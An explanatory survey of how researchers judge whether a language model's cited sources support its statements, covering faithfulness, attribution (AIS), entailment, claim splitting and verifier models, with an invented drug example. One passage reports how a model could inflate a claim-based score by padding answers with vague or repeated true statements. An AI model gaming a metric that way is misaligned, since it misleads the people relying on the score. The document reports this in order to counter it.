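# Judging whether a language model's statements are supported by the sources it cites

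## What it means for a source to support a statement

Citation evaluation means checking whether the sources cited in a text support what the text states. It grew into a research field once large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of writing to produce more of it) began to answer questions in prose with numbered references. Readers assume that a cited page contains the information in the sentence that cites it. It often does, but the page may instead cover another subject or report a narrower result than the sentence states. The model may also have written the sentence from memory and added a plausible link afterwards.

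The field is young and its vocabulary is unsettled. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveys 134 papers on generating text with evidence, 96 of them from 2024, and counts 300 evaluation metrics. Three quarters of the papers use the term citing, 62% attributing and 13% quoting, with some using more than one, and only two evaluation frameworks appear in more than one paper. The survey lists attribution (whether content traces back to a source), citation (whether the answer names the right source) and correctness (whether the content is accurate) as separate dimensions, because a system can do well on one and badly on another.

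### An invented example

The following source and answer are invented. There is no drug X and there was no such trial.

> Source [1]: "In a 12-week trial of 240 adults over 65 with mild hypertension, systolic pressure fell 6 mmHg more on drug X than on placebo. People with diabetes were excluded. The authors suggest the drug may also slow kidney disease. Nine of 120 people on the drug stopped because of dizziness, against two of 120 on placebo."
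>
> Answer: "(1) Drug X lowers blood pressure by 6 mmHg [1]. (2) It was tested in 240 adults over 65 [1]. (3) It also slows kidney disease [1][2]. (4) Doctors now prescribe it widely."

Source [2] is an unrelated page about drug prices.

Only sentence (2) is clearly supported. Sentence (1) gives the right number but omits the patients, the duration and the comparison with placebo. Sentence (3) presents a suggestion from the trial report as fact, and one of its two citations is irrelevant. Sentence (4) has no citation, and neither source addresses its claim.

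### Faithfulness, factuality and support

A claim is a single statement from an answer that someone can check on its own. A passage is the part of a source's text that the checker compares with the claim.

A single passage supports a single claim if a careful reader would agree that, according to the passage, the claim is true. Faithfulness is a text's agreement with its given source, whether or not the source is right, while factuality is its agreement with the world, whatever the source contains.

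A statement can easily have some of these properties but not others. Sentence (4) may be true, in which case it is factual but not faithful to the material the model was given. If source [1] contained a typing error and the real difference in blood pressure was 4 mmHg, an answer that repeated the 6 would be faithful and supported by its citation, but false. When there are several sources, a statement can also be faithful without being supported by the source it cites. If the answer had cited [2] for the 240 adults, the claim would still agree with the material as a whole, but [2] is a page about prices.

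The contrast between faithful and factual text comes largely from research on automatic summaries. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had three annotators examine each of 2,500 one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Four systems of the time had written most of the summaries, and the rest were the journalists' own opening sentences. Maynez and colleagues called any part of a summary that the article did not support a hallucination, which was intrinsic if it misrepresented information in the article and extrinsic if it added information from elsewhere. For example, in summarizing an article about the choice of a Conservative candidate for mayor of London, one system called his rival Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor", which is an intrinsic hallucination. Another system added that the election was in 2016, which is correct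 but extrinsic, because the article did not mention the year.

The best of the four systems produced a faithful summary 26.9% of the time, and a further 7.8% of its summaries were unfaithful but true. More than 90% of its hallucinations were false. The journalists' sentences were also mostly unfaithful, with 76.9% containing something that the article did not support. Maynez and colleagues did not check whether these additions were true, because they presumed that journalists who knew the story had added correct details. If so, a lack of support was a good sign of falsehood in the machine summaries but not in the human ones. The systems were weak by present standards, so the 90% figure can't be assumed to hold for current models.

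The word "hallucination" is now generally used for both faults, meaning generated content that its source does not support or that is false. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, calls the first faithfulness hallucination and the second factuality hallucination. Readers of a hallucination rate need to know which of the two the researchers counted.

How much hangs on this can be seen in an experiment by Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. They took questions that come with a short reference answer, let three small models write fuller answers, and formalised two ways of labelling an answer *a* against its reference *R*. With *R* ⊨ *c* meaning that the reference gives sufficient evidence for claim *c*, the labels are:

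- faithfulness: *a* is a hallucination if it contains any claim *c* for which *R* ⊭ *c*;
- factual correctness: *a* is a hallucination if it contains any claim *c* for which *R* ⊨ ¬*c*, or any specific factual claim (a date, a name, a number) that is untrue.

A source can fail to support a claim without contradicting it, as happens whenever an answer adds a true detail that the short reference lacks. A human annotator labelled 900 answers for factual correctness, and a second annotator independently labelled 300 of them, with good agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Valjakka and colleagues then gave the same answers to seven LLM judges, which are general language models instructed to act as graders. With faithfulness-style instructions, GPT-5.4 flagged 381 answers that the human had accepted and missed only 4 that the human had rejected, in total across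 the three models. When the instructions distinguished absence from contradiction, it wrongly flagged 76 and missed 47. Claude Opus 4.7's wrong flags fell much less, from 84 to 54.

These flags were wrong only because the target was factual correctness. Valjakka and colleagues point out that faithfulness is often the proper target when a text is meant to be based on given evidence, as an answer with citations is. Sentence (4) of the example should fail a check for support, even though it would pass a check for contradictions.

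### Attributable to Identified Sources

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the most careful definition of support, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). Later automatic metrics build on it. In this definition, a system supplies a sentence *s* and *P*, which is one or more parts of a larger collection of documents, such as a paragraph of Wikipedia. The sentence is attributable to *P* if a "generic hearer" would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm the statement "According to P, s".

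This test only makes sense if *s* has a definite meaning, so Rashkin and colleagues apply it to standalone propositions, which are declarative sentences that a reader can interpret once the time of speaking is fixed. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" qualifies, although its truth depends on the date. "He was 25 years old" does not qualify, because the reader can't tell who "he" is. "George Harrison was 25 years old" doesn't qualify either, because it doesn't specify when he was that age.

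Few sentences in a real answer stand alone in this way. In the paper's running example, a user asks for George Harrison's first solo album, and the system names "Wonderwall Music", released in November 1968. The user then asks how old he was when it came out, and the system replies that he was 25 years old. To judge the reply, the hearer has to replace it with its explicature, a linguistics term for a paraphrase that has the same truth conditions as the original in its context but can be understood without the preceding conversation. The hearer then compares the explicature, "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released", with the source.

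The source in the example is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the month of the album's release, but not his age at the time. The hearer has to work out his age by subtraction, and Rashkin and colleagues still accept the claim as attributable. A source can therefore support a claim without stating it explicitly. It is less clear how much the hearer may infer or assume. In another of their examples, the source gives the running times of three films (178, 179 and 201 minutes), and the claim is that the whole "Lord of the Rings" trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the hearer must also know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all the times refer to the cinema versions. Rashkin and colleagues list this as a hard case, and the "chosen level of confidence" allows different answers.

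The full definition has four conditions: the system must supply *P*; the sentence must be interpretable in its context; its explicature must be a standalone proposition, which excludes questions and commands; and the explicature must pass the "according to" test. In the drug example, the explicature of sentence (2) is "Drug X was tested in 240 adults over 65", and most readers would affirm it based on source [1]. A very strict reader could object that only 120 of them took the drug. Sentence (4) fails because it comes with no source.

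### The human study

Rashkin and colleagues tried the definition on four datasets: two of questions and answers in conversation, one of news summaries, and one of sentences that describe a table. Nine full-time annotators, none with a background in linguistics, were trained for the task, and five of them rated each item.

In the first stage of the protocol, the annotator sees the model's output and any earlier conversation, but not the source, and decides whether all of the information is interpretable. If it is, the annotator then sees the source and decides whether it fully supports all of the information, answering "no" if even one detail is unsupported.

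Annotators don't see the source at first because people are cooperative readers who fill gaps in what they read, especially when the missing information is in front of them. One example in the guidelines is a summary in which seismologists "put the magnitude at 7.9", with no mention of which earthquake. An annotator with the article open would fill in Kathmandu and barely notice that it was missing from the summary. Rashkin and colleagues found that withholding the source was crucial for strict judgments of interpretability.

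Agreement on the support question was fair to good. Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.69 for news summaries, 0.74 for tables, and 0.76 and 0.79 for the conversations. Any two annotators gave the same verdict about nine times in ten. Alpha for interpretability varied much more, from 0.46 for the summaries to 0.91.

Agreement with experts was lower. The experts, two of the paper's authors, judged 50 items from each of two datasets and agreed on joint verdicts. The annotators' agreement with those verdicts on support had an alpha of only 0.61 for one dataset and 0.54 for the other. Most of the disputed items were vague, and the experts tended to be stricter. One disputed answer was about a charity fund of the singer John Mayer, while the cited text referred mostly to "mayer". The annotators accepted the text as support, but the experts thought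 it might be about someone else.

The scores also differed as expected. On one of the conversation datasets, models fine-tuned for the task that could read the relevant document gave attributable answers in 87% to 88% of the interpretable cases, compared with 22% to 25% for similar models without the document. Human writing again scored poorly when the writers had not set out to stick to a source. Only 54% of the interpretable reference summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail were attributable to their articles. One summary said the football club Blackpool was at the bottom of its division, which a sports journalist would know but the article did not mention.

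The AIS guidelines told annotators to ignore whether the source itself was correct or trustworthy, so AIS measures support, not factuality. Annotators also had to mark an output as "not fully attributable" if it misrepresented the source through misleading wording, missing context or a slightly changed detail. An answer that dated the opening of the New York subway to "late 1904" failed because the source gave only "1904". In borderline cases, annotators were told to consider whether the source would agree with the interpretation, a rule borrowed from the ethics handbook of the American broadcaster NPR.

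### Entailment

Automatic methods usually replace the imagined hearer with entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) defines a set of sentences *T* as entailing *h* if *h* is true in every possible world where all of *T* is true. Some entailments depend only on the form of the sentences. For example, "Tom is tall and thin" entails "Tom is tall" whatever the adjectives mean. Others depend on the meaning of words, as when "Tom is thin" entails "Tom is not overweight".

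Research on language technology has mostly used a looser concept of entailment than linguists do. Researchers call the task of deciding whether one text follows from another "recognising textual entailment" or "natural language inference". The *7th TEXTUAL ENTAILMENT CHALLENGE @ TAC 2011* (2011), a competition run by the American standards institute NIST, used the definition that had become standard: *T* entails *H* if a human reading *T* would typically infer that *H* is most likely true. The reader may use background knowledge. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) uses firmer wording. It labels a claim "entailed" if it is definitely correct given the text, "contradicted" if it is definitely incorrect, and "neutral" otherwise. According to *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020), some critics think the task has drifted so far from the linguists' concept that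 it should not be called entailment.

These notions of support can lead to different verdicts on the same claim. The source for "Drug X can cause dizziness" reports that nine people on the drug and two on placebo stopped treatment because of dizziness. Most readers would think the claim likely, but it could be false even if the source is true, since the gap could be due to chance. A program's verdict will depend on which notion its training examples followed. *Entailed Between the Lines* also finds that most existing collections of examples lean heavily towards explicit entailments, which follow from wording and grammar, over implied ones, which take a further step of reasoning or world knowledge. Harrison's age would be an implied entailment.

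Entailment is nevertheless a reasonable stand-in for faithfulness. In the BBC study, an entailment program's scores had a correlation of 0.43 with human judgments of faithfulness, while measures of word overlap reached 0.20 at best. The program's scores had a correlation of only 0.26 with factuality, which is consistent with the distinction between faithfulness and factuality. Maynez and colleagues also warned that the measure is easy to game, because a document always entails a copy of its own first sentence.

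The same weakness appears where the AIS guidelines are stricter. Suppose an answer about drug X included only this sentence about side effects: "Two people on placebo stopped because of dizziness." Source [1] entails the sentence under any definition. An annotator following the guidelines would have good grounds to reject it, since it leaves out the nine people on the drug and misleads the reader. A program that tests only for entailment would have no basis for rejecting it.

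### The steps of an evaluation

In practice, evaluating a cited answer takes four steps. First, the evaluator divides the answer into claims and rewrites each so that it can be understood on its own. In sentence (3), this means replacing "it" with "drug X". Second, the evaluator looks for the passage in the cited source that bears on each claim. Third, a person or a verifier (a program, such as an LLM judge) decides whether the passage supports the claim. Fourth, the evaluator combines these verdicts into a score, commonly citation recall, the share of statements needing support that are fully supported by their citations, and citation precision, the share of citations that help support their statement. A mistake at any step carries over into the next. For example, if the evaluator replaces "it" with the wrong drug, even a perfect verifier will return the wrong verdict.

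## Dividing an answer into claims that can be checked

Judged as a whole, the drug X answer is unsupported, because neither source mentions how often doctors prescribe the drug. But a reader given only that verdict wouldn't learn that the number of patients is right. A single sentence can also be too large a unit to judge. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, give the example "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was a mathematician, but he was English, so any single verdict on the sentence is either too generous or too harsh. Dividing it into four claims lets a checker credit the correct parts, locate the errors, and find the relevant passage for each part more easily.

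To divide an answer into claims, a program called the splitter selects the statements that need checking, splits them into single claims, and rewrites each claim so that it makes sense without the rest of the answer. The splitter is nearly always a language model with written instructions.

### Selecting statements

Answers contain greetings, advice and opinions as well as statements of fact, and advice such as "try to use public transportation" can't be checked against a source. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) had three annotators go through 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot assistant and mark each sentence that contained at least one verifiable factual claim. In the final sample, 63% of sentences did. Agreement between the annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.44 in the first practice round and 0.72 in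 the main round.

Many sentences mix content that can be checked with content that can't. One Copilot answer contained the claim that an explosion can spin a neutron star to "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second. A source could confirm the figure but not the adjective. Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's tool for splitting answers into claims, rewrites such a sentence to keep only the checkable part.

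*Factcheck-Bench* (2023), a test set for automatic fact-checkers, also labels each claim after the split as a factual claim, opinion, not-a-claim or other. Of its 678 claims, 661 were factual, so selecting the factual ones made little difference, but selection matters much more for chatty answers like Copilot's.

### Splitting

Min and colleagues introduced FActScore in 2023 to check machine-written biographies against Wikipedia, and later methods for splitting text into claims followed its approach. It prompts a model to break down one sentence at a time into "independent facts", after showing it eight worked examples. The examples seem to matter more than the instruction. When Wanner and colleagues kept the examples but changed the instruction to split as much as possible, they got identical claims for a test sentence about the mathematician John Nash.

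There is no obvious point at which to stop splitting. Metropolitansky and Larson start from "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which clearly contains two claims. But the claim about California can be divided again, into "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". Wanner and colleagues based their own splitter on Bertrand Russell's theory of atomic facts, so that each claim describes a property of one thing or a relation between two. Their splitter produced an average of 43.5 claims per biography, compared with 20.2 for the coarsest splitter they tested.

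People and programs also sometimes divide the same sentence into different numbers of claims. In *Factcheck-Bench*, human annotators and ChatGPT did so for 66 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT made more claims in 48 of those cases. Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, say that how finely to split the text and how much context to keep with each claim are consequential modelling choices.

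### Making each claim readable alone

Researchers call the rewriting step decontextualisation. The usual definition, which goes back to Choi and colleagues (2021), in effect requires the explicature used in the AIS definition. The splitter replaces pronouns with names and adds any subjects, times and places the sentence left out.

It can be hard to tell whether a claim has enough context. Metropolitansky and Larson discuss a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles, in which a host's free-market views clash with "John Smith's support for government regulations". The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a fact-checker might find that Smith opposes regulation of healthcare and wrongly reject it.

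They therefore propose testing whether the missing context changes the verdict. For a claim *C*, a model writes *C*<sub>max</sub>, a version that includes as much of the available context as possible. A search collects separate evidence for each version (*E*<sub>C</sub> for *C* and *E*<sub>max</sub> for *C*<sub>max</sub>), and a verifier decides whether each version is supported by its own evidence. The context mattered if the two verdicts differ. With Google Search as the source of evidence, the verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13.0% of claims, depending on the splitter.

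For a further 8% to 10% of claims, the short and full versions both had support, but the evidence for the short version did not support the full one. This can happen when a splitter reduces "Miller has been described as the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies" to "Miller has been described as an architect", and the search finds a John Miller who designs buildings. Such a mix-up is less likely when a citation specifies which source to check, but an evaluator with the correct source can still misjudge a claim that lacks its context.

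When adding context to a claim, the splitter may fill a gap with the wrong detail. In one of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, an answer said that "these technologies" could make healthcare more affordable, meaning digital tools such as health apps, but the extracted claim also credited brain mapping, immunotherapy and smart pills. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) cites Gunjal and Durrett (2024) for the finding that too much added context makes claims harder to verify.

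### Four methods compared

FActScore's instruction does not mention opinion, advice or ambiguity, so the model splits whatever the sentence contains. Sarkar and colleagues note that FActScore has a label for irrelevant claims, but this label applies only after the split.

VeriScore (Song and colleagues, 2024) handles selection, splitting and rewriting with a single set of instructions. The model receives the target sentence along with the three sentences before it and the one after, and returns either a list of claims or "No verifiable claim". This should exclude opinion and advice, but the method does not treat ambiguous sentences separately. *Beyond Precision* (2026) adopts VeriScore's extraction step unchanged.

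Gunjal and Durrett's "molecular facts" method covers only the rewriting of claims. It targets claims whose main name could belong to several people, and the rewriting model has to add details that identify the right one. Metropolitansky and Larson object that the model must always choose one person, and that it relies on its memory rather than on the answer. Relying on memory is a particular problem when checking citations, because a remembered detail may be true but absent from the cited source, and the claim would then fail because of a detail the model added.

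Claimify is the only one of the four that can decline to interpret a sentence. After selection, a model looks for words with an unclear reference and for grammar that allows several readings, as in "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B", which might mean that both advances happened at both companies or that one happened at each. If a group of readers would probably agree on the meaning, given the question and the surrounding text, the model rewrites the sentence to state that meaning. Otherwise Claimify sets the whole sentence aside, including any parts that are clear. It puts inferred context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so that a checker can see what the splitter added.

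Metropolitansky and Larson ran four splitters on the Copilot answers, using the same version of GPT-4o for all of them. They included SAFE, which extends FActScore's instructions and adds a rewriting step, but did not test FActScore itself. The fourth splitter, DnD, splits and rewrites in one step.

| Splitter | Claims extracted | Sentences yielding a claim | Claims that follow from the answer | Checkable information covered |
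|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 24,185 | 98.7% | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| DnD | 29,036 | 96.5% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| VeriScore | 7,475 | 40.4% | 99.2% | 56.1% |
| Claimify | 12,533 | 58.3% | 99.0% | 87.6% |

DnD extracted almost four times as many claims as VeriScore from the same answers. VeriScore's claims were the most faithful to the answers, but they missed 44% of the checkable information, so a verifier would not detect errors in that part. DnD's claims covered the most checkable information, but about one in nine did not follow from the answer.

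Claimify has the best balance in these figures, but they come from its own developers and a single dataset. A language model made most of the judgments behind the last two columns, though its labels agreed well with manual checks of small samples. The coverage figures leave out sentences that Claimify dropped as ambiguous, so it wasn't penalized for them. There can't have been many, since exclusions of all kinds came to 9% of sentences.

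### What a claim can lose

Suppose that a more careful answer about drug X contained the sentence "The drug may slow kidney disease in adults over 65 [1]." Source [1] reports that the authors suggest such an effect, and everyone in the trial was over 65, so most readers would accept the citation. A splitter could produce any of these claims from it:

- "Drug X slows kidney disease in adults over 65." The word "may" has gone. The verifier should reject this claim, and the answer loses credit for a statement it never made.
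- "Drug X may slow kidney disease." The age group has gone. The verifier should accept this claim, but nobody has checked the age group. If the answer had said "in adults over 40", the splitter could have produced the same claim and the error would have gone unnoticed.
- "Drug X is a treatment for adults over 65." The splitter has turned a limit on one claim into a separate claim, which is in neither the answer nor the source.

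Some prompts for splitting an answer into claims can lead a model to remove expressions of uncertainty. The prompt in *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) instructs the model to preserve dates, quantities, negation and the period to which a claim applies, but also not to include "hedges". This may be meant only to keep stray phrases such as "it seems" off the list of claims, but a model that followed the instruction literally would also delete "may".

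Claimify would probably discard the sentence before splitting it. Its instructions give "AI could lead to advancements in healthcare" as an example of a sentence with nothing to verify, and in one test it removed the statement that some threatened organisms "may not survive much longer". A cautious sentence then adds nothing to the answer's score, while a bolder one, "the drug slows kidney disease", goes on to the verifier. But Claimify keeps statements about what someone said, so it would probably keep "The trial's authors suggest that the drug may slow kidney disease" as a claim.

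Other recent instructions guard against these losses. *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026) asks for facts that are "granular but not oversegmented" and forbids the model to generalise beyond the answer. The annotation guidelines in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) require each claim to carry all its essential context, and warn annotators that some claims will look long as a result. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) has the model copy claims exactly as written, even implausible ones, so that it doesn't correct them. But the claims must also be standalone sentences, which can conflict with exact copying because replacing a pronoun changes the wording.

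An evaluator can also compare each claim with the sentence it came from. "May slow" does not establish "slows", and a statement about people over 65 does not establish one about everybody, so this comparison should catch all three faulty claims. Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding any claim that fails this check. The content that a discarded claim should have carried is still missing, so the evaluator also needs to know whether the remaining claims cover the whole sentence. *DecMetrics* (2025) measures this coverage automatically, using an entailment model.

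Recent splitters may not make such mistakes often. *VetScore* (2026), which presents a method for checking long answers to veterinary questions, reports a manual review of 120 text segments and their claims. Eleven segments had faulty claims, and in five of these the meaning had shifted slightly. Correcting the claims changed the scores of the affected segments by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 when averaged over all 120. The faults therefore had little effect on average scores, but they could still matter to a reader who relies on the verdict on a single sentence.

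### How the splitter changes the score

Wanner and colleagues measured how much a score depends on the splitter. They took biographies of 500 people written by each of 12 language models and split the same biographies into claims with seven splitter configurations. They then calculated the FActScore, which is roughly the percentage of claims that Wikipedia supports. The average score ranged from 24.1% to 35.3% depending on the configuration.

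Most of that range comes from one splitter, which used a grammatical parser to divide sentences and then a language model to clean up the results. It produced claims such as "Rights are civil" and "The bachelor possessed a master's degree", and the original sentences supported only 86% of its claims. Without this splitter, the averages ranged from 33.0% to 35.3%.

How finely a splitter divides the text doesn't by itself explain the remaining differences. The finest splitter produced more than twice as many claims as the coarsest, but both gave an average score of 33.0%. The choice of splitter also affects some models' scores more than it affects the averages. GPT-4's biographies scored 51.1% with the Russell-inspired splitter and 55.9% with FActScore's own.

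The choice of splitter can also change how models rank. With FActScore's splitter, Alpaca 65B scored 46.9% and InstructGPT 43.6%, but with the coarsest splitter Alpaca scored 42.8% and InstructGPT 43.2%. GPT-4 fell from first place to third with the parser-based splitter. A difference of two or three points between systems therefore means little if the evaluators used different splitters.

Removing the claims that the original sentence did not support raised most scores but did not bring the splitters' scores closer together. Without the parser-based splitter, the averages then ranged from 35.6% to 38.0%, about as wide a range as before. Inaccurate claims are only part of the reason that scores differ between splitters. Even when every claim is faithful to the answer, the splitter determines how many times each piece of information is counted.

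### Trivial and repeated claims

A score that counts all claims equally is easy to inflate. Suppose an answer contains four claims and the source supports two, for a score of 50%. Adding four supported but trivial claims, such as "Drug X is a drug," raises the score to 75% but tells the reader nothing new. According to *Core* (2024), a model can exploit this by writing vague statements that are almost certain to be true, or by repeating and paraphrasing the facts it is most likely to have right. The paper proposes counting only claims that are both informative and unique.

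Splitters can cause the same inflation even when the answer was not written to exploit the scoring. Wanner and colleagues noticed that many of FActScore's claims repeat an earlier claim with one detail added. If the shared part is wrong, every claim in the series fails, and if it is right, it earns credit several times. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) confirms this repetition with human ratings of claims from 25 model responses. The raters, who did not know which splitter had produced which claims, found FActScore's claims highly complete but almost never unique.

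Lists can have a similar effect. One worked example in Claimify's instructions is a sentence in which two people discuss how mentorship and networking can lead to promotions and raises. The sample answer divides it into twelve claims, one of which is an accidental duplicate, whereas a sentence with a single fact would count as one claim.

Repetition also makes splitters harder to evaluate. Wanner and colleagues rate a splitter by the average number of its claims that the original sentence supports, and their own scored highest, with 42.3 per biography. A splitter that produced every claim twice would score even higher, so they also examined the claims by hand.

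Some evaluations now limit the number of claims. *ForeSci* (2026), a test of AI systems' judgment about future research, instructs the model to ignore duplicates and generic advice and to stop at a fixed maximum. *Decomposed Entailment* allows at most four claims per sentence and ten per answer. A limit reduces padding, but ten claims would leave most of a long cited report unchecked.

### When splitting helps

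The main argument for splitting an answer into small claims is that it shows where the errors are. If the whole Babbage sentence is marked "unsupported", the reader still has to find out which parts are wrong. Checking each claim separately shows that the problems are "French" and "food critic". This is useful even if splitting doesn't make the verdicts more accurate.

The evidence on whether splitting an answer into smaller claims makes fact-checking more accurate is mixed. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) notes that some earlier studies found that splitting helped and others found that it hurt. *MiniCheck* (2024), a study of small, cheap verifiers, tested splitting each claim into two to four smaller ones and counting the original as supported only if all of them were. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed, while the small verifiers' accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others.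 Since splitting multiplied the cost by two to four, the paper advises against it until it clearly improves accuracy.

Later work found that splitting helps most when the parts of a statement should receive different verdicts. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) reports relative improvements of up to 20% on claims with conflicting parts. *CREDENCE* (2026) found the greatest benefit on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims. In one case, a verifier misjudged a compound claim about nerve cell degeneration but reached the right verdict once it judged the direction of the effect separately. The choice of splitter also affected accuracy. CREDENCE's splitter, which preserves names and reporting verbs (such as "suggest"), led to accuracy 1 to 22 percentage points higher than FActScore-style splitting on all five datasets.

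How finely an answer should be split also depends on the verifier. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that verifiers did not perform best at the level of detail existing splitters produce, and introduced a small additional model trained to adjust the split to the verifier. This may improve the verdicts, but it makes scores harder to compare because two evaluators with different verifiers would count different claims in the same answer.

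*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting a statement into smaller claims improved accuracy only when each claim came with evidence chosen for it. When the verifier received the same evidence for every claim, splitting brought no improvement on two of the datasets, and the paper warns that it can make results worse. A citation at the end of a sentence creates this situation because every claim in the sentence is checked against the same page. To benefit from splitting, the evaluator has to find a separate passage for each claim. For drug X, one claim would be checked against the line about the 240 adults and another against the line about kidney disease.

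## Deciding whether a passage supports a claim

Once the evaluator has a claim and a passage, a verifier compares them. Most verifiers score how well the passage supports the claim, usually from 0 to 1, and then turn the score into a verdict with a cut-off, usually 0.5. *MiniCheck* writes the verdict as *M*(*D*, *c*), which is 1 if document *D* supports claim *c* and 0 if it doesn't. When a claim comes with several documents, one of them has to support the whole claim alone.

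Verifiers differ mainly in which model produces the score. Researchers first reused entailment models and later trained small models specifically to check claims. Many now use a general language model.

### Entailment models and long sources

An entailment model estimates how likely it is that the passage entails the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. Only entailment counts as support.

Small models can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a cited source may run to many pages. A common solution, which takes its name from SummaC (a 2022 method by Laban and colleagues), is to cut the source into windows *w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub> and so on, compare the claim with each one, and keep the highest score:

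score(*D*, *c*) = max<sub>k</sub> P(*w*<sub>k</sub> entails *c*)

Scoring each window separately and taking the maximum works well when one window contains all the evidence for the claim. Suppose the windows are single sentences and the claim is "Drug X lowered blood pressure in a trial that excluded people with diabetes." The first sentence of source [1] gives the blood pressure result and the second gives the exclusion. Neither sentence entails the claim on its own, so the verifier should reject it, even though the two sentences together support it. Longer windows would help, but not if the two facts were pages apart. Taking the maximum also allows a claim to pass because of one favourable window, even if another part of the source qualifies what that window says.

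Other early verifiers include AlignScore (2023) and a large entailment model that Honovich and colleagues released in 2022 with TRUE, a study of automatic consistency checks. *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the TRUE model, known as AutoIS, became the most commonly used automatic evaluator of attribution. It also cites earlier work showing that AutoIS often makes mistakes when a claim needs several pieces of evidence.

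*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) used an entailment model with SummaC-style windows to grade cited briefs that a small language model had written on a laptop. The share of supported claims rose from 45% to 58% when the writing model saw 1,500 characters of each retrieved source instead of 400. Moving the cut-off for counting a claim as supported anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7 changed the percentages, but the improvement remained, as it did when a different verifier graded the same claims. The comparison between the two settings is therefore more reliable than either percentage.

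### Small verifiers trained on synthetic examples

Most entailment datasets pair short texts and don't prepare a model for claims that combine several facts. *MiniCheck* illustrates the difficulty with a broadcast discussion about airlines. One speaker reports that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control. Another replies that he accepts this for weather but not for labour. A summary states that experts disagree with the airlines about both. To find the error, a verifier has to combine the two speakers' remarks and detect that the summary is wrong only about weather.

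Real errors of this kind are expensive to collect and label, so the MiniCheck researchers had language models produce training examples. One method starts with a claim written by a person:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into single facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when read together.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that conveys all of these sentences in its own words. The claim and this document form a supported example.
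4. GPT-4 writes another document with one of the sentences left out. If a further check by GPT-4 finds that the remaining information no longer supports the fact, the claim and the new document form an unsupported example.
5. The facts are recombined into smaller claims, which are paired with the same documents. A document that lacks one fact still supports any claim that doesn't include it.

For the fact "Drug X was tested in adults over 65", the two sentences might be "Drug X was tested at a clinic in Leeds" and "The Leeds clinic admits only adults over 65 to its trials." If the second sentence were removed, the document would still mention drug X, a clinic and a trial, but not the patients' age. A verifier that relied on shared words would still accept the claim, and training on such pairs teaches it to reject claims like this.

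The other method starts with a real document, which makes the text less artificial. The researchers split the document into three parts and have GPT-4 summarise each in one sentence. They then remove sentences from each part one at a time and check automatically which facts in its summary the remaining text still supports. They also compare each summary with the other two parts, which sometimes support the same fact in different words.

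The two methods produced about 14,000 examples. The best MiniCheck model, which has 770 million parameters (adjustable numbers), was trained on these and 21,000 examples from an existing entailment collection. AlignScore was trained on 4.7 million examples and was less accurate. Since GPT-4 wrote and checked much of the data, MiniCheck presumably learned GPT-4's standard for what counts as support.

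Later verifiers return more than a yes or no. For *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to insert errors of 11 types into correct texts, producing about 90,000 faulty examples. Their models name the type of error, mark the words that contain it and propose a correction. On their own test set, the 14-billion-parameter version distinguished faulty from correct texts 89% of the time. That figure covers factual errors as well as unfaithful ones, so it doesn't measure support alone. A version trained to answer only yes or no did better on several other test sets, so the extra detail can reduce accuracy.

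Synthetic errors also do not always turn out as intended. Xu and colleagues checked 1,240 of theirs by hand for the test set, and only 66% met all the criteria. They repaired many of the rest, but nobody checked the full training set by hand.

### Language models as judges

An LLM judge needs no special training. The evaluator gives it the passage, the claim and an instruction to return a verdict. The instruction may also tell the judge to explain its reasoning first, or to quote the sentence it relied on so that a person can check it. A program then reads the verdict from the reply.

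The judge's instructions have to define support. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, do Rosario and Atef (2026) told GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to judge only from the evidence. It had to reject a claim if any materially important part was missing from the evidence, contradicted by it, wrong about a number or date, too broad in scope, or embellished. Small omissions in such a list can matter. Before publication, the two researchers noticed that their instructions for another verifier listed wrong names as a reason for rejection but Astra's did not, so they added it and ran Astra again.

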